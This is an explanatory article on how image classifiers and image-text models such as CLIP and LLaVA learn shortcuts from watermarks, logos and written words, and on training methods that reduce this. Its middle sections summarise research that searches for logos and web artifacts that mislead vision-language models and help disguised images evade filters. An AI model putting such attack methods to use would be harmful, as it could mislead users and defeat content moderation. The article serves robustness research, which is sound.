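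The model decides by adding up the scores in its map, so a high score on the tag directly raises the total. But the published evidence consists of selected maps, with no count of how often the tag scored highly and no test with the tag erased. The task also differed from ordinary classification, since anything more common in PASCAL VOC horse photographs than in ImageNet would have helped. The result shows that deep networks can learn the tag, but not that they learn it as readily as the Fisher-vector classifier.

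*Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables* (2024) recreated the problem with ImageNet photographs of horses and zebras, adding artificial watermarks to 10 percent of the horse training images, or 5 percent of all the images. The method looks for parts of an image that change the predicted class when altered. In one example, altering the watermark changed the prediction from "horse" to "zebra". No zebra image had an added watermark, so an image with one was always a horse. This made the watermark more informative than the tag in the 84 percent example.

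### Chinese watermarks and the carton class

Networks learned to associate Chinese watermarks with cartons from ImageNet itself, without researchers planting the shortcut. Unlike the horse tag, the watermark is missing from the validation images, so the shortcut lowers the benchmark score for cartons. ResNet-50 gained 40 points on carton images in ImageNet-W, which shows that it had been missing many cartons because they lacked the watermark. Together with the higher probability of "carton" on other photographs, this gain is strong evidence that the network had learned to treat the text as a sign of a carton and was not merely confused by an unfamiliar shape.

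The horse and carton cases show that a single accuracy figure can't reveal a shortcut. The figure is misleadingly high when the mark is equally common in the training and test images, and mediocre for no obvious reason when the mark occurs only in training.

### How many units respond to watermarks?

*Mark My Words* looked for watermark detectors inside 20 networks trained on ImageNet, none newer than 2021, including AlexNet, several versions of ResNet and VGG, and two vision transformers. It used 998 photographs, nearly one for each ImageNet class, and four watermarked copies of each, one with Chinese characters, one with Latin letters, one with Hindi characters and one with numerals.

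Each mark was a random string of seven symbols at font size 30 on a 224 by 224 image. Its position was random, but it was always fully visible. The letters and characters came from the 20 most common in each script. Seven Chinese characters of that size would span about 210 pixels, almost the full width of the image, so these marks were much larger than a broadcast logo.

The researchers recorded how strongly each unit responded to the marked and unmarked images. They examined the 1,000 class logits as well as the features in the layer before them. For each unit, they computed the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen marked image activates the unit more than a randomly chosen unmarked one. An AUC of 0.5 means that the unit can't tell them apart, and 1 means that it always responds more strongly to marked images. A unit with an AUC of 0 separates them equally well, but responds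 more strongly when there is no mark. To count both kinds of detector, the study also used

d = max(AUC, 1 - AUC),

which runs from 0.5 for no ability to 1 for perfect separation.

Chinese watermarks produced clearly higher scores than the other three kinds. The classes that responded most to Latin letters, Hindi characters and numerals tended to be things that normally contain text, such as "web site" and "book jacket", so their response is reasonable. The classes that responded most to Chinese characters had no such connection to text. Besides "carton", the study names "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe" as affected. Some other classes responded to the absence of Chinese text, which did not happen with the other scripts.

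Nearly all the networks had some class logits that were sensitive to Chinese watermarks. GoogLeNet, a convolutional network from 2014, had up to 285 out of 1,000. Several networks, including DenseNet-161, ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet, also had features with d above 0.95 in the layer before the logits. Developers often reuse this layer when they adapt a network to a new task, so the sensitivity can carry over to classifiers that never trained on marked images. The researchers tried removing the most sensitive features before reusing the layer.

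The affected classes support the idea that the networks learned these links from watermarked training images. Online shops sell brooms, aprons and safes, so many photographs of them plausibly came from Chinese shopping sites. However, the study did not count how many training images in each class had a watermark. Part of the difference between scripts may also come from how much of the image the marks altered, as with the texts tried for ImageNet-W.

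The number of classes that networks predict more often because of a watermark could be much smaller than 285. The paper does not give the score a class needed to count as sensitive, and the score measures how well a class's logit separates watermarked images from unmarked ones, not whether predictions change. Suppose the logit for "safe" averages -5 on unmarked photographs, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and a watermark adds 3 to it. If the values are normally distributed, the AUC is about 0.92. But the logit still averages only -2, far below a correct class with a logit of 10, so the prediction doesn't change.

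### Marks on medical images

Medical images often have letters, arrows and measurements on or near the edge, and these can differ between hospitals. If one hospital treats more severe cases, its style of marking may predict the diagnosis. *Localized Shortcut Removal* (2022) describes a chest X-ray collection with a lot of text, markers and equipment in the corners. A classifier could use these as shortcuts if they correlate with the diagnosis, but their presence alone doesn't show that it does.

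*Mark My Words* cites earlier research on skin cancer classifiers that relied on pen marks and pneumonia classifiers that relied on patient information in X-ray images. Pen marks are already on the skin when the photograph is taken, so they aren't overlays, although a classifier can learn to rely on them in the same way. Text that a hospital's software adds to an X-ray is an overlay and is much closer to a broadcast logo.

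*Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022) added artificial marks to chest X-rays to control how closely the marks were linked to the diagnosis. The experiment assigned a different symbol to each of five findings in the CheXpert dataset. On average, 81 percent of the training images had symbols for the findings that were present, 9 percent had symbols for findings that were absent, and 10 percent had none.

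For each finding, the researchers made two marked versions of the test set, one with the symbol on every image that had the finding and one with it on every image that didn't. A classifier that relies on the symbol should do very well on the first and very badly on the second. It may also do poorly on the original X-rays, because they lack the symbol. The link between symbol and finding was much stronger than the one between the tag and horses in PASCAL VOC, so the experiment can show what classifiers can learn, but not how often ordinary X-ray markings mislead them.

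### Why attribution maps need a removal test

An attribution map divides up the score for the image as it is, whereas a removal test measures how the score changes when part of the image is removed, so the two can give different results. Suppose a unit adds up the evidence for "horse" but its output can't exceed 10. The animal and the watermark each contribute 8, so the unit outputs 10. Relevance propagation assigns 5 to each, which makes the watermark look responsible for half the score. But erasing the watermark would lower the score only from 10 to 8.

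A map for one class is also weak evidence about the margin between classes. A watermark may raise the logits for "horse" and "cow" by the same amount, so that it looks important in both maps but doesn't change which class ranks higher. Conversely, Karmon and colleagues found that maps often gave little weight to adversarial patches that had changed the prediction.

The maps themselves can also be unreliable. Bykov, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *How Much Can I Trust You?*, examined a photograph of a castle that VGG16 classified correctly. Relevance propagation highlighted both the castle and a lamppost beside it. The researchers then computed maps from many versions of the network, each with a random set of units switched off. The castle's relevance was positive in nearly all the versions, but the lamppost's was positive in some and negative in others. A single map would have suggested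 that the lamppost supported the prediction, when even the direction of its influence was uncertain, and a map could mislead in the same way about a watermark.

The remedy is to change the mark and classify the image again. A *removal test* erases the mark to check whether the classifier depends on it. An *insertion test* adds the mark to clean images to check whether it can mislead the classifier. Both are useful because a classifier may recognise untagged horses well and still mistake a tagged car for a horse. To check whether the erasure itself affects the prediction, a tester can erase a similar area elsewhere in the image.

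Insertion tests are most informative when they include both matching and mismatched marks. In *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* (2021), 30 percent of the training images in each of two classes had a line of three pixels in the upper left corner, red for one class and blue for the other. The classifiers were tested on images with the usual colour for each class, with the colours swapped, and with no line. Using both colours can distinguish a learned link between colour and class from general disturbance, because a classifier disrupted by any line should do about equally badly with either colour.

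The same design would work for a channel's logo. If most of the ski jumping in a classifier's training archive came from one sports channel, a tester could add logos to new, clean frames to test the classifier.

| Logo added | Ski-jumping frames labelled "ski jumping" | Other frames labelled "ski jumping" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 1% |
| Sports channel | 97% | 12% |
| Another channel, same size and place | 89% | 2% |

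The other channel's logo has little effect, so a mark in that corner is not enough to cause the errors. The sports channel's logo makes "ski jumping" more likely whether or not the frame shows ski jumping, as we would expect if the classifier had learned the logo as evidence. An ordinary test on frames from the same archive would mainly show the gain from 90 to 97 percent, because few frames of other subjects would have that logo.

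## Why do models trained on captioned images respond to logos and words?

Image-text models such as CLIP learn from pictures and their captions instead of a fixed list of labels. Web captions often repeat words and brand names that are visible in the picture, so these models learn to use writing and logos as evidence of what an image shows. The horse tag and the carton watermark misled classifiers because they were common in one class of the training images. A written word can mislead an image-text model without such a link, because the model compares the image with the class names themselves.

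The evidence comes from handwritten notes, words added by software, and the logos of brands and organisations. None of it measures how ordinary broadcast logos affect these models.

### How an image-text model chooses a class

An image-text model consists of two networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and the text encoder turns a piece of text into a vector of the same length. *Zero-shot classification* means choosing the class whose written name best matches the image, without training on labelled examples of the task. As *Pixels still beat text* (Fort, 2021) describes, the model encodes the image and a description of each class, compares the image vector with each description's vector, and chooses the closest match.

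The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

The dot product u · v multiplies the vectors' corresponding numbers and adds the results, and |u| and |v| are the vectors' lengths. The similarity is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

Suppose each vector has only three numbers, the first for clocks, the second for taxis and the third for everything else. The class name "clock" has the vector (1, 0, 0) and "taxi" has (0, 1, 0). A photograph of a clock in a street has the vector (3, 2, 9), whose length is √94, or about 9.7. Its similarity to "clock" is 3/9.7 = 0.31 and its similarity to "taxi" is 2/9.7 = 0.21, so the model chooses "clock".

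Writing "taxi" in a corner of the image adds 1.2 to the second number and leaves the first, the evidence for a clock, unchanged at 3. The vector becomes (3, 3.2, 9), with a length of about 10.0. It now points more towards "taxi" than "clock", so "taxi" overtakes "clock" by 0.32 to 0.30.

| Image | Similarity with "clock" | Similarity with "taxi" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 0.31 | 0.21 | clock |
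| Clock, with the word "taxi" | 0.30 | 0.32 | taxi |
| Clock, with an unrelated logo | 0.28 | 0.18 | clock |

The logo in the last row adds 1.2 to the third number. This lowers both similarities but doesn't change their order, as one would hope for a logo unrelated to either class.

CLIP multiplies the similarities by about 100 before the softmax, so small differences in similarity become large differences in probability. The gap of 0.02 in the second row gives "taxi" a probability of 88 percent. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) includes a real photograph of a clock for which the word "taxi" has almost exactly this effect. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, though, and adding a word to an image does not simply increase one of them by a fixed amount.

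Because the user supplies the class names, the same overlay can be harmless in one task and harmful in another. A channel logo containing the word "SPORT" matches no class name when the classes are dog breeds, but it could lead the model to mislabel frames as "sport" when an archive sorts them into "sport", "news" and "weather".

### How much a written word can do

According to *QuISE* (2026), a paper on defending models against misleading text, Goh and colleagues showed in 2021 that a written label could override what a picture shows. In 2022, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau traced the effect to CLIP's image encoder, where written and visual concepts overlap.

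In early tests, Fort wrote class names on paper and digitally pasted them onto CIFAR-10's small photographs. Without a label, CLIP classified 87.37 percent of the test images correctly. With the right name pasted on, it classified all 10,000 correctly, and with a wrong name it typically chose the wrong class. The word was probably the clearest thing in pictures that small. A correct label did not protect against adversarial noise, which could still change the answer to another class.

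Westerhoff and colleagues made a more careful comparison. They took 1,162 photographs of objects, each with an unrelated word handwritten on a sticky note beside the object. In a second version, they painted over the word in the colour of the note, and in a third, they put the word back digitally in a plain font. The note is part of the scene, but the digital word is an overlay. All three versions contain the note, so the note can't explain the differences.

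Handwritten words reduced the accuracy of 99 image-text models by an average of 26 percentage points when the models had to choose between the object's name and the written word.

| Model | No word | Handwritten word | Digital word |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI's training data | 99.1% | 40.1% | 26.6% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, LAION-2B | 98.7% | 69.2% | 52.3% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, WebLI | 99.2% | 81.4% | 75.5% |

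Guessing between the two options would give 50 percent accuracy. OpenAI's model scored well below that, so it chose the word over the object more often than not. Among models that were at least fairly accurate without a word, digital text misled them on about 43 percent of images on average, compared with about 31 percent for handwriting. Clean, machine-made fonts, which broadcast logos also use, are easier to read.

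In other respects, the test is much harsher than real television overlays. The misleading word was always one of the two possible answers, whereas most channel names are not class names. The result shows what happens when an overlay spells a wrong answer, but it is weak evidence about the effect of the letters "BBC" in the corner of a wildlife film.

### Why web captions teach a model to read

CLIP trains on large batches of images and captions. The model has to give each image a higher similarity with its own caption than with the other captions in the batch. Suppose one image in a batch of 4,096 is a book cover, and its caption contains the title. Probably no other caption does, so the model can find the right one by matching a few letters, without learning what a book looks like.

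In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) checked how often this opportunity arises by running text-recognition software on the nearly 2 billion images of LAION-2B, a web collection used to train many image-text models. About 55 percent of the images contained text. In 61 percent of those, at least one of the visible words also appeared in the caption.

They also erased the text from images, and the average similarity between image and caption in OpenAI's CLIP fell from 0.336 to 0.297. Erasing similarly shaped areas that were not based on the image's own text reduced it only to 0.326, so most of the drop came from losing the words rather than from damage to the picture. Large lettering did not usually produce a higher similarity than small lettering, and small words could dominate the score, so a mark that covers under 1 percent of the frame may still affect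 the score.

The way people filter these collections probably strengthens the habit. LAION-2B contains only pairs to which OpenAI's CLIP gave a similarity of at least 0.28, and captions that repeat words visible in the image are more likely to pass. Westerhoff and colleagues reported results that fit this explanation when they compared ViT-B/16 models trained on differently filtered versions of the same web collection. The model trained on the unfiltered version scored 88.7 percent on the handwritten words, and the one trained on pairs selected by CLIP's similarity scored 71.2 percent. A filter that removes poor captions may also make a model better at everything, including reading, so the comparison doesn't prove that repeated words alone made the difference.

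Lin and colleagues tested the cause more directly by training CLIP models on selected images. Using 12 million pairs and a ResNet-50 image encoder, they got the following zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet:

| Training images | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 36.0% |
| Only images without text | 40.9% |
| Only images with text | 12.9% |

In experiments with 3 million image-caption pairs, models trained only on images containing text recognised words better than models trained on a random selection. Learning to recognise words apparently reduced how much they learned about what things look like.

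Models can learn to link brand logos with captions, as they do with words. If many captions for photographs of trainers contain "Adidas", a model can learn to link the three stripes with the name and with shoes. A model could also link a channel's logo with the titles or subjects of its programmes, since Lin and colleagues found screenshots of TV programmes among the images with the highest caption similarity. However, no study seems to have counted such pairs.

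Text in an image can also lower the image's similarity to its caption. When Lin and colleagues removed the text, the similarity rose for some of the images they examined. Their examples include a watermark and a name printed on a bag, neither of which had much to do with the rest of the picture.

### Logos that a model links with a class

*SLANT* tests whether logos mislead image-text models by searching a large set of logos for ones that do. To build this set, the researchers used CLIP to rank the images in CC12M, a collection of 12 million captioned web images, by how well they matched descriptions of logos. They kept the top 1 percent, about 87,000 images. In a sample of 200, only 2 percent were not logos.

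For a chosen class, such as "traffic light", the search then works as follows:

1. It pastes one logo into the upper left corner of a set of ImageNet photographs.
2. It counts how often CLIP labels the results "traffic light".
3. It repeats this for every logo and keeps the 50 with the highest counts.
4. A person removes any logo that really does depict a traffic light.

The last step matters because a drawing of a traffic light is reasonable evidence for that class. The logos that remained for "traffic light" mostly combined red, green and other signal colours without depicting a traffic light.

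The researchers then pasted one to four of the selected logos into the corners of ImageNet photographs, clockwise from the upper left, and used a CLIP model trained on LAION-2B to classify the images among all the classes. Accuracy fell markedly for each of the four target classes, and fell further with each added logo. *SLANT* plots these results as curves but does not state the exact accuracies.

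Precision, the share of images labelled "traffic light" that really show one, fell even more steeply and in some cases came close to zero. Precision can fall this far without a large loss of overall accuracy, because only 50 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images show traffic lights. Suppose CLIP correctly labels 40 of the 50 and wrongly labels 10 other images "traffic light", for a precision of 80 percent. If a logo adds 2,500 false traffic lights, precision drops below 2 percent, but overall accuracy falls by at most 5 points. Someone looking only at overall accuracy might not be alarmed, even though the results would be useless to a user searching an archive for traffic lights.

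Four logos also cover more of the image than one, but random logos had little effect, so hiding the corners can't explain much of the loss. The selected logos are the 50 most harmful out of 87,000, so a typical channel logo is unlikely to be among them for any particular class. However, the search covered only four of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and a logo that has no effect on "starfish" may be strongly linked to another class.

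The effect was strongest when the picture contained no real evidence for the answer. In another experiment, models had to choose between opposite adjectives, such as "greedy" and "generous", for a photograph of a face. A face shows neither trait, so even a slight influence can decide the choice. As the researchers added logos, the share of negative choices approached 100 percent. The Adidas logo was one of those that led a model to choose "greedy". *SLANT* also reports that logos can make automated content moderation less reliable.

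*Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, by the same group, widened the search from logos to any text or graphics found in web images. Its tasks included judging a person's age, whether someone was smiling, the model of an aircraft and the country where a photograph was taken. Text misled the models most, even though the researchers excluded exact class names. For instance, "Senors" pushed the answer towards "senior". Graphics containing words came next, and graphics without words had the smallest effect, though it was still substantial. Brown logos and animal symbols pushed answers towards "brown hair", and red and white designs pushed them towards "Japan".

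As a control, the study counted a success only if the model classified the image correctly when a plain mask covered the same area, which rules out errors caused by hiding something important. Small and semi-transparent marks also misled the models, so a faint broadcast logo is not necessarily harmless. The marks carried over from one model to another, as one would expect if the links come from the web's captions and not from quirks of a particular network. But the researchers chose the marks and their positions for their effect on the models, and some of the tasks had only two to four classes, so the success rates are far higher than an ordinary logo's would be.

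### Is training on language the cause?

*SwordBench* compared CLIP and SigLIP, which were trained on captioned images, with DINOv2, which was trained on images alone. The test watermarks spelled "husky" across photographs of cats and "church" across photographs of goldfish.

| Photograph and watermark | CLIP | SigLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, "husky" | 42 points lost | 16 points lost | 0 |
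| Goldfish, "church" | 24 points lost | 12 points lost | 0 |

The researchers suggest that DINOv2 was unaffected because it was never trained to attend to text. This is plausible, but the evidence is limited. Each class had only 50 test images, so CLIP's loss of 42 points represents 21 cat images, and SigLIP's loss of 12 points represents 6 goldfish images. Even if none of DINOv2's 100 answers changed, the true rate of changed answers could be as high as about 3 percent. Other pairs of object and word might also have affected DINOv2.

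For this test, the researchers trained a small classifier on each model's image vectors, using photographs marked with the names of their own classes. They did this rather than use zero-shot classification, which DINOv2 can't do because it has no text encoder. All three classifiers had the same chance to learn that the watermark predicts the label. Only those built on CLIP and SigLIP appear to have relied on it, which suggests that the words were easier to find in these models' vectors than in DINOv2's.

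The three models differ in much more than their use of language. CLIP's image encoder was a ViT-L/14, a much larger network than the ViT-B versions of SigLIP and DINOv2. Those two were close in size, so size alone can't explain the gap between them. However, they were trained on different images and for different tasks. DINOv2's images were chosen for training on images alone and may contain less writing.

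Lin and colleagues ran a better test of whether captions are enough to cause the problem. They removed every LAION-2B image in which their software had found text, applied further quality filters, and trained a CLIP model on the remaining 107 million pairs. They measured how well models recognise words by rendering single words on blank backgrounds and computing each picture's similarity with the word it showed.

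| Model | Training pairs | Similarity of a pictured word with the word itself | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP trained on images without text | 107 million | 0.163 | 52.6% |
| CLIP trained on an unfiltered web collection | 128 million | 0.268 | 17.6% |
| OpenAI's CLIP | 400 million | 0.317 | 63.3% |
| CLIP trained on LAION-2B | 2 billion | 0.368 | 66.6% |

The first two models trained on collections of similar size, so the small amount of data can't explain why the first was so much worse at recognising words. The first model also had three times the second's ImageNet accuracy, so it wasn't weak in general. It learned from captions like the others, but its images contained little writing to match them with. Training on language therefore produces a strong response to written words only if the images also contain text that the captions repeat. Lin and colleagues did not test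 the model on photographs with misleading overlays, so how much robustness it gained is unknown.

Classifiers trained without captions can also learn to rely on overlays. ImageNet classifiers learned the carton watermark from labels alone, and a classifier built on DINOv2 could learn a channel's logo in the same way if the logo predicted the label in its training images. Captions teach a more general skill than this single link between a mark and a class. CLIP can respond to a word in an image as the name of a class, even if the user defined that class after CLIP was trained.

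None of these comparisons isolates the role of language, which would require training the same network on the same images with and without captions. For now, the best-supported explanation is that training on captions lets models use new words and brand names as evidence, and that how strongly these affect predictions depends largely on how much repeated text the training data contains.

### Multimodal assistants

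Assistants such as GPT-4o and Claude accept pictures as well as text. Many such models connect an image encoder to a large language model, which answers questions about the picture. LLaVA, an openly available example, uses one of OpenAI's CLIP encoders. *SLANT* found that logos selected for their effect on CLIP also swayed LLaVA's judgements of people.

Westerhoff and colleagues gave 11 assistants the sticky-note photographs and asked them to pick the object from the same two options.

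| Assistant | No word | Handwritten word | Digital word |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion parameters | 97.5% | 58.4% | 61.5% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion parameters | 99.0% | 84.9% | 85.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% | 87.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% | 94.6% |

On its own, the CLIP encoder inside LLaVA scored only 33.9 percent on images with handwritten words. The larger LLaVA used the same encoder and scored 84.9 percent, so the encoder's output must still have contained enough information to identify most of the objects. A capable language model can apparently tell "a clock" from "the word taxi", which a comparison of two similarities can't do. Larger models did not always do better. LLaVA with 13 billion parameters did no better than the version with 7 billion, and the middle-sized of three Gemma 3 models did worse than the smallest.

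Assistants can also report words that aren't in the picture. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Map Logos to Text via Semantic Entanglement*, tested whether models could distinguish logos that contain text from logos that are pure symbols. Four assistants were right at least 99.5 percent of the time on logos made only of text. When shown pure symbols, they often reported text anyway, usually the brand's name.

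| Assistant | Symbol-only logos for which it reported text |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% |
| Qwen3-VL | 56% |
| LLaVA 1.6 | 66% |

Models shown McDonald's golden arches without any letters answered "McDonald's" and often described the word as visible. Prompts to extract only readable text did not solve the problem. In LLaVA, 32 numbers in the image representation best predicted these errors. Setting them to zero reduced the errors by about 30 percentage points and lowered accuracy on real text by 3 points, while zeroing 32 random numbers changed almost nothing. LLaVA's link between symbol and name therefore seems to depend on a small part of the representation.

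The exact rates deserve some caution because the paper describes its set of especially difficult logos as stylised text in one place and as symbols without text in another, so the annotators may have labelled the images inconsistently. The experiment also tested answers about the logo itself, not about an object in a photograph that also contains a logo. Recognising a brand is often useful, and an assistant that wrongly claims to see the word "McDonald's" on a sign may still identify the dog beside it.

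The finding suggests that a television logo can act like a written name even if it contains no letters. NBC's logo is a stylised peacock, and "peacock" is one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. An image-text model could respond to the logo as a picture of the bird, as the name of the network, or as neither. Pasting the logo onto a few thousand photographs would show which.

All of these assistants date from 2025 or earlier, and a brief search found no comparable classification test of models released in 2026. GPT-4o already lost fewer than 5 points to words chosen to mislead it, so newer assistants may well lose even less, but that is a guess. A good result for them would also be weak evidence about the many archives and search tools that still compare CLIP vectors directly, without a language model to interpret the encoder's output.

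## Can training teach a classifier to ignore overlays?

Training can make a classifier largely ignore marks like those in its training images. It is much less effective against new kinds of mark, and removing one shortcut can make the classifier depend more on another. The experiments used text, icons, visible watermarks, small corner patches and symbols on X-rays, but no real channel logos. A broadcaster could easily try the simplest remedy, since it has its own logo on file.

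### Adding marks at random

The simplest remedy is to add overlays to the training images without regard to their labels. Each time an image comes up in training, the software does the following:

1. It decides by chance whether to add a mark, for example with a probability of one half.
2. It draws a mark from a collection, then a position, a size and an opacity, all independently of the label.
3. It blends the mark into the image with the earlier formula for x'.
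4. It trains the network on the result with the original label.

If the software marks a share q of the images, training minimises

(1 - q) E[ℓ(f(x), y)] + q E[ℓ(f(x'), y)].

Here f(x) is the classifier's output, y is the correct label, ℓ is the loss, and E is the average over all images and random draws. If the marks make a network's answers worse, the second term is high, so training pushes the network to rely on other features.

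In the earlier horse example, the copyright tag was on 100 of 500 horse images and 19 of 9,500 others, so 84 percent of the tagged images showed horses. If the software adds the same tag, in its usual corner, to a random half of all images, about 300 horse images and 4,760 others will have it. Only 6 percent of the tagged images will then show horses, close to the 5 percent in the whole collection. Seeing the tag should now raise the log-odds of "horse" by 0.18 instead of 4.6. For the car photograph, whose log-odds of "horse" were -3 without the tag, adding it would raise the probability of "horse" from 4.7 to 5.6 percent instead of to 83 percent.

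Adding tags at random does not change how strongly a missing tag suggests that an image does not show a horse. In this example that hardly matters, because most horse images had no tag to begin with. But if 90 percent of them had one, untagged images would be only a tenth as common among horse images as among other pictures, and adding tags at random would not change that ratio. The classifier could still miss untagged horses, much as ImageNet classifiers miss cartons without the Chinese watermark. Preventing this takes more horse images without the tag, either new photographs or old ones with the tag erased.

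Keeping the original label is right only if the object is still recognisable, because wrong labels can do a lot of damage. In one experiment, *Peel, Don't Whack* randomised the backgrounds of bird photographs but left a watermark linked to the label in place. When 5 percent of the training images also had a bird of the wrong class pasted in, accuracy in the worst group fell from 93.4 to 63.4 percent. An opaque mark over the object should do less harm, because it doesn't show the wrong animal, but limiting the size and opacity of the marks is still sensible.

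### Penalising a changed answer

Training on images with random overlays changes a network's answers only indirectly, through the loss on those images. *Stability training* adds a direct penalty for giving different outputs for two versions of the same image. *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2016) addresses small accidental changes such as compression and resizing. In one of its examples, a network gave "fox" a probability of 27 percent in one video frame and 63 percent in the next, although the two frames looked the same.

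For each image, their method minimises

ℓ(f(x), y) + α D(f(x), f(x')),

where D measures the difference between the two outputs and α sets the strength of the penalty. A common choice for D is the KL divergence, Σ p ln(p/p'), where p and p' are the probabilities of each class without and with the change. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal. In the parking-meter example, the overlay changed the probabilities of "parking meter" and "traffic light" from about 76 and 23 percent to 47 and 52 percent, which gives a divergence of 0.18. The penalty doesn't use the label, so in principle it can also be applied to unlabelled frames.

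Zheng and colleagues added random noise to copies of the training images but computed the ordinary loss only on the clean images, because training on noisy copies in the usual way had hurt the network. That usual training had lowered its score on a task that ranks similar images from 7,312 to 6,300 with moderate noise and to 5,065 with strong noise. The stabilised network was better than the original at recognising near-duplicate images after compression, resizing or cropping, but they did not train it with overlays.

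Computing the ordinary loss only on the original images leaves the tags in the horse photographs, so the first term of the formula still rewards the shortcut while the second discourages it. The result depends on α. Training on randomly marked images weakens the link between the tags and the horse label, and the penalty can then be an optional addition.

The stability penalty may add little. In the bird photographs of *Peel, Don't Whack*, randomising both the background and the watermark raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2 percent with the penalty and 98.0 percent without it. The penalty also made labelling mistakes more harmful. When 10 percent of the training images were labelled with the wrong bird, worst-group accuracy was 85.9 percent with the penalty and 96.9 percent without it.

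### Does the protection extend to new marks?

Training on one mark reduces the influence of the features that respond to that mark. A mark with a different shape or colour may activate other features, whose influence the training did not penalise. Training on varied marks should therefore protect better than training on one, but only to the extent that new marks resemble those used in training.

In 2023, Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues tested this in *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations* with 22 ways of disguising ImageNet photographs, based on tricks people use to get forbidden pictures past automatic filters. The disguises include overlays of text, icons and other images, as well as high-contrast borders, adversarial patches, swirls and rotated blocks. They are all far more severe than a faint channel logo, and the researchers made each as harmful as they could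 while keeping the object recognisable in at least 48 of 50 sample images.

Networks could train on 19 kinds of image alteration, and the researchers kept three for testing: a colour pattern laid over the image, low-contrast triangles, and a photograph tilted and placed in another picture. Half of the training images were unaltered. The table shows accuracy on 16 broad classes, weighted equally. The two comparison models never trained on the alterations.

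| Disguise | ResNet-50, trained on 19 disguises | ViT-B/8, large vision-only pretraining | CLIP ViT-L/14, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | 99.1% | 88.0% |
| Text | 89.3% | 96.2% | 65.7% |
| Icons | 87.8% | 88.2% | 76.2% |
| Other images | 87.5% | 88.5% | 80.1% |
| Colour pattern, kept for testing | 36.1% | 86.6% | 76.8% |
| Triangles, kept for testing | 22.1% | 89.3% | 70.6% |
| Tilted photograph, kept for testing | 34.7% | 71.5% | 82.2% |
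| Right under all three kept for testing | 5.4% | 61.9% | 55.5% |

ResNet-50 handled text and icon overlays well after training on them, but it classified only 5.4 percent of images correctly under all three new overlays. A ResNet with four times as many layers reached 6.6 percent. The transformer ViT-B/8 did far better without training on any of the overlays, so using a stronger pretrained model can help more than training on many overlays. CLIP scored lowest on text overlays, as expected, because it can recognize written words.

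Training on one kind of disguise gave some protection against related kinds. Training on text overlays alone significantly raised accuracy on the colour pattern. But when Stimberg and colleagues added the 19 disguises to the training data one by one, accuracy on unseen disguises rose mainly after they added a related kind, and many additions brought no improvement. Training on disguised images slightly increased clean accuracy, so augmentation does not always cause the damage that Zheng and colleagues saw from noisy training images.

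The researchers also tried *adversarial training*, which computes noise meant to cause errors as the network learns and trains the network to resist it. The noise could change each pixel value by at most 4/255. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on the new disguises, which is unsurprising because a logo usually changes the pixels it covers far more than such noise does.

Poor transfer matters most to a service that receives images with unknown marks. It matters less to a broadcaster, which can train on its own logo, including any greyed or anniversary versions, and needs the protection to extend only to small differences in scale, opacity and background.

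### Why erasing regions does not remove a shortcut

*Random erasing* fills a randomly placed rectangle in each training image with a plain colour or noise and keeps the label. The network must then recognise objects from the rest of the image, which should help when an overlay covers part of an object. Random erasing doesn't teach the network to ignore a misleading mark, because the filled rectangle is not evidence for any class.

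Random erasing also does not break a link between a mark and a label. Suppose it removes the horse tag from 20 percent of the tagged images. About 80 tagged horses and 15 other tagged images are left, so 84 percent of the tagged images still show horses. Random erasing removes tags from both groups in the same proportion, so the remaining tags are as informative as before.

Stimberg and colleagues compared random erasing with six other common augmentations, using a ResNet-50 that never trained on the disguises. All seven raised the share of images that the network classified correctly under every one of the three new disguises. Only CutMix, which pastes in a piece of another training image, and MixUp, which blends two whole images, improved accuracy on each disguise separately. Both also mix the labels in proportion, so they train the network to count the added content towards the label,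 whereas it should ignore an overlay.

These methods did almost nothing against watermarks linked to classes. In *MiMu*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) added phrases about image protection, such as "copyright" or "license", to photographs in nine classes. Each class had its own watermark, in varying fonts, sizes, colours and positions. A large vision transformer classified 73.6 percent of test images correctly when they had another class's watermark. The figure was 73.5 percent with MixUp, 73.1 percent with CutMix and 73.4 percent with Cutout, which blanks out a square much as random erasing does.

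### Giving more weight to the exceptions

Training can also rely on images in which the mark and the label disagree. The horse collection has four groups:

| | With tag | Without tag |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 100 | 400 |
| Something else | 19 | 9,481 |

Weighting each of the 19 tagged non-horse images by 100 in the loss, and each of the 9,481 untagged ones by 0.8, makes the tag equally common among horse and non-horse images. Horses then make up 5 percent of the total weight of tagged images and 5 percent of the total weight of untagged images. Unlike adding tags at random, reweighting also corrects what the lack of a tag indicates.

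Relying so heavily on 19 photographs is a weakness. According to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), very large networks may memorise the training images that lack a shortcut instead of learning the relevant features. A network could likewise memorise the 19 exceptions and keep using the tag on new images.

Reweighting also requires somebody to know which images have the mark. *Peel, Don't Whack* compared three established methods that differ in how they use such group labels:

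- GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) concentrates training on whichever group currently has the highest loss. It needs group labels for all training images.
- Just Train Twice, or JTT, trains a network briefly and then gives more weight to the images that it got wrong, in most of these experiments 100 times as much. It needs group labels only for a separate validation set, which is used to choose the best version.
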